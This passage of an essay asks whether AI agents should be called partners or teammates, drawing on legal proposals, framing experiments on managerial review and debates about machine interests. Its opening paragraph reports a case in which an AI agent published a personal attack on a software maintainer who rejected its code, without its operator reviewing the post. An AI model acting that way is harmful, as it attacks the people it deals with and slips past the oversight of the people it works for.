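Calling an AI system a partner can also blur responsibility for what it does. In February 2026, according to Yao, a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had written and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom, including to blog, and had not reviewed the post. Describing the agent as the operator's teammate makes it tempting to blame the agent instead of the operator. But under a Californian law known as AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape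 liability just by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

Finally, a "teammate" sounds like something that deserves trust in Baier's sense, which involves relying on another's goodwill. Users may have good reason to rely on an agent, but if they expect goodwill from it, they may not think to ask what its developer wants.

### The case for calling it a partner

Defenders of the word "partner" can reply that an agent, unlike a camera, can negotiate with other people. Yao distinguishes using a tool, where a person controls each step, from joint planning, where a person sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it. Someone who thinks of an agent as a camera may give it a goal and leave it unsupervised without considering what it will agree to.

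The word can also set a standard for designers. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* argues that we should judge the design of the whole collaboration, particularly whether each side can monitor the other. If they can't, actions that are each correct can combine to cause harm. For example, the woman might cancel the hall because fewer guests are coming, just as her agent pays the deposit.

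Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would require an agent to check its actions against the user's limits, be open about what it does not know, confirm important steps while it works, and keep a log that a court could examine. An agent that met this standard would have woken Heyneman, or waited until morning, before agreeing to the sponsorship.

These are good requirements, but they don't depend on calling the agent a partner. Yao borrows from the law on contractors, employees and professional advisers, and denies that AI systems are co-agents in the full moral or legal sense. A homeowner who doesn't regard her builder as a partner can still insist that he ask before spending more than the agreed sum.

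*Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a research review, gives a more practical reason to treat AI as an active partner: people who hesitate to accept it as a team member underuse it. Underuse is a problem only when the AI is reliable enough for the role. For example, a nurse's patients may be safer if she ignores an unreliable system.

### AI as an actor in society

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further in *The Digital Gorilla* and count some advanced AI systems as a fourth societal actor, beside people, the state and enterprises. They say this claim is about what the systems do and does not depend on whether the systems are conscious or count as persons. We already treat companies as actors without supposing that they have feelings.

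They think lawmakers rely too much on comparisons with older technology. A law that treats an AI system as a product tends to focus on defects, and one that treats it as a platform focuses on content and data. Either kind of law may overlook how the system concentrates power. They want checks and balances among the four actors, like those in a constitution that separates powers.

This proposal's weakness is that most of its examples already have an actor behind them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mention systems that screen job applicants and approve loans, but employers and banks run those systems. Counting a bank's software as a separate actor could let the bank blame the software. The category would be more useful for a system whose effects its owners could neither predict nor control, and for the combined effects of many systems that nobody coordinates. Even then, an actor is not necessarily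 a partner. Hostile states, for example, are actors, but they design checks on each other because they aren't partners.

### What changes when the software gets a name

Researchers have begun to test whether the label affects how people behave. AEA RCT Registry's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment scheduled for January 2026, led by Emma Wiles of Boston University with colleagues at the consultancy BCG's research institute. They gave documents with planted errors to managers in human resources and finance. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, they told one group that the work came from an AI tool the managers had used, another that it came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that it came from Alex, a human employee.

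In a preliminary draft of the results, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports no statistically significant effect of the labels across the whole sample. The label did seem to matter to managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their organizational or workflow charts (23% did). The table compares the "AI employee" and "AI tool" labels in that group.

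| Outcome among managers with AI on the chart | Effect of "AI employee" label |
|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | Down 7 percentage points (about 16%) |
| Requests for further review | Up 22 points (about 44%) |
| Responsibility assigned to the manager | Down about 9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | Up about 8 points |

According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one manager told researchers that when something goes wrong, people at work ask why an AI agent called Kevin made a mistake. Yet managers checked work most carefully when they thought a human had done it, so they did not simply treat the AI employee as a person.

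Fortune (2026) reported that treating AI as an employee makes workers worse at their jobs. That goes beyond the evidence, since most managers showed little effect. Success reports that only 813 of the 1,261 responses counted as reliable. If 23% of those 813 came from organizations with AI on the organization chart, the striking results compare groups of only about 60 managers. The results need to be replicated, but they make sense, because calling software an employee may mean little until an organization treats it as one.

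*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four other studies of blame, which did not vary the label. About 1,800 participants imagined that a two-member bank team had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. It was unclear which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was a second person. They did so even when they imagined being the human member themselves. This seems to be because people see AI as having less autonomy. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and people may blame themselves less readily when their own jobs are at risk.

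In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people judged a legal decision in which the AI had a small, medium or large part. As the AI's part grew, the average rating of human responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

These results are compatible because people may blame an AI less than they would blame a human colleague, but still blame it more as it does more of the work or gets an official job title. Blaming the AI is a problem when a person still has to sign off the work, because nobody can discipline an AI. Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing each agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for what it produces. If a company did this, the agent's name or title would probably not matter.

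All these experiments were brief. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, finds that people's view of an AI as a teammate or a tool changes with experience. The effect of a label might therefore fade or grow after a year of working with the system.

### If machines have interests

If an AI system had interests of its own, such as an interest in not suffering, people could object that the partnership exploits it. A person who worked every night without pay, could not resign and might be switched off at any time would not be anyone's partner. Nobody has shown that current systems have such interests, but there is no reliable test that would rule them out.

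Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that large language models are not cooperative partners in conversation, because we don't owe them the respect we would owe such partners. People who converse cooperatively care about getting things right for each other, which is a form of respect, and we ought to respect those who respect us. By the same reasoning, anyone who insists that her chatbot is a real partner should accept that she owes it respect. Lewis and colleagues would accept this, since they want people to treat machines as relatives rather than slaves, but most companies that advertise AI teammates presumably would not.

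Bryson argued in 2010 that people should not build machines to which they would have such obligations. This is sensible advice if developers know how to follow it, but they may not, because nobody knows which features of a system would give it interests.

Asking the machine whether it objects would not settle the matter. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious probe designed to want above all to fly into the sun and send back data until it dies. It would go gladly, but its makers gave it that desire for their own purposes. The same worry arises about people whose values someone else has shaped, except that the probe has no earlier values to return to.

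A developer can still take simple precautions. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models' welfare matters, which it said was highly uncertain. That November it promised not to delete any model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. These measures give a model a limited way out of a conversation and some chance of running again, but they do not let it refuse to work for the company, which a human partner could do.
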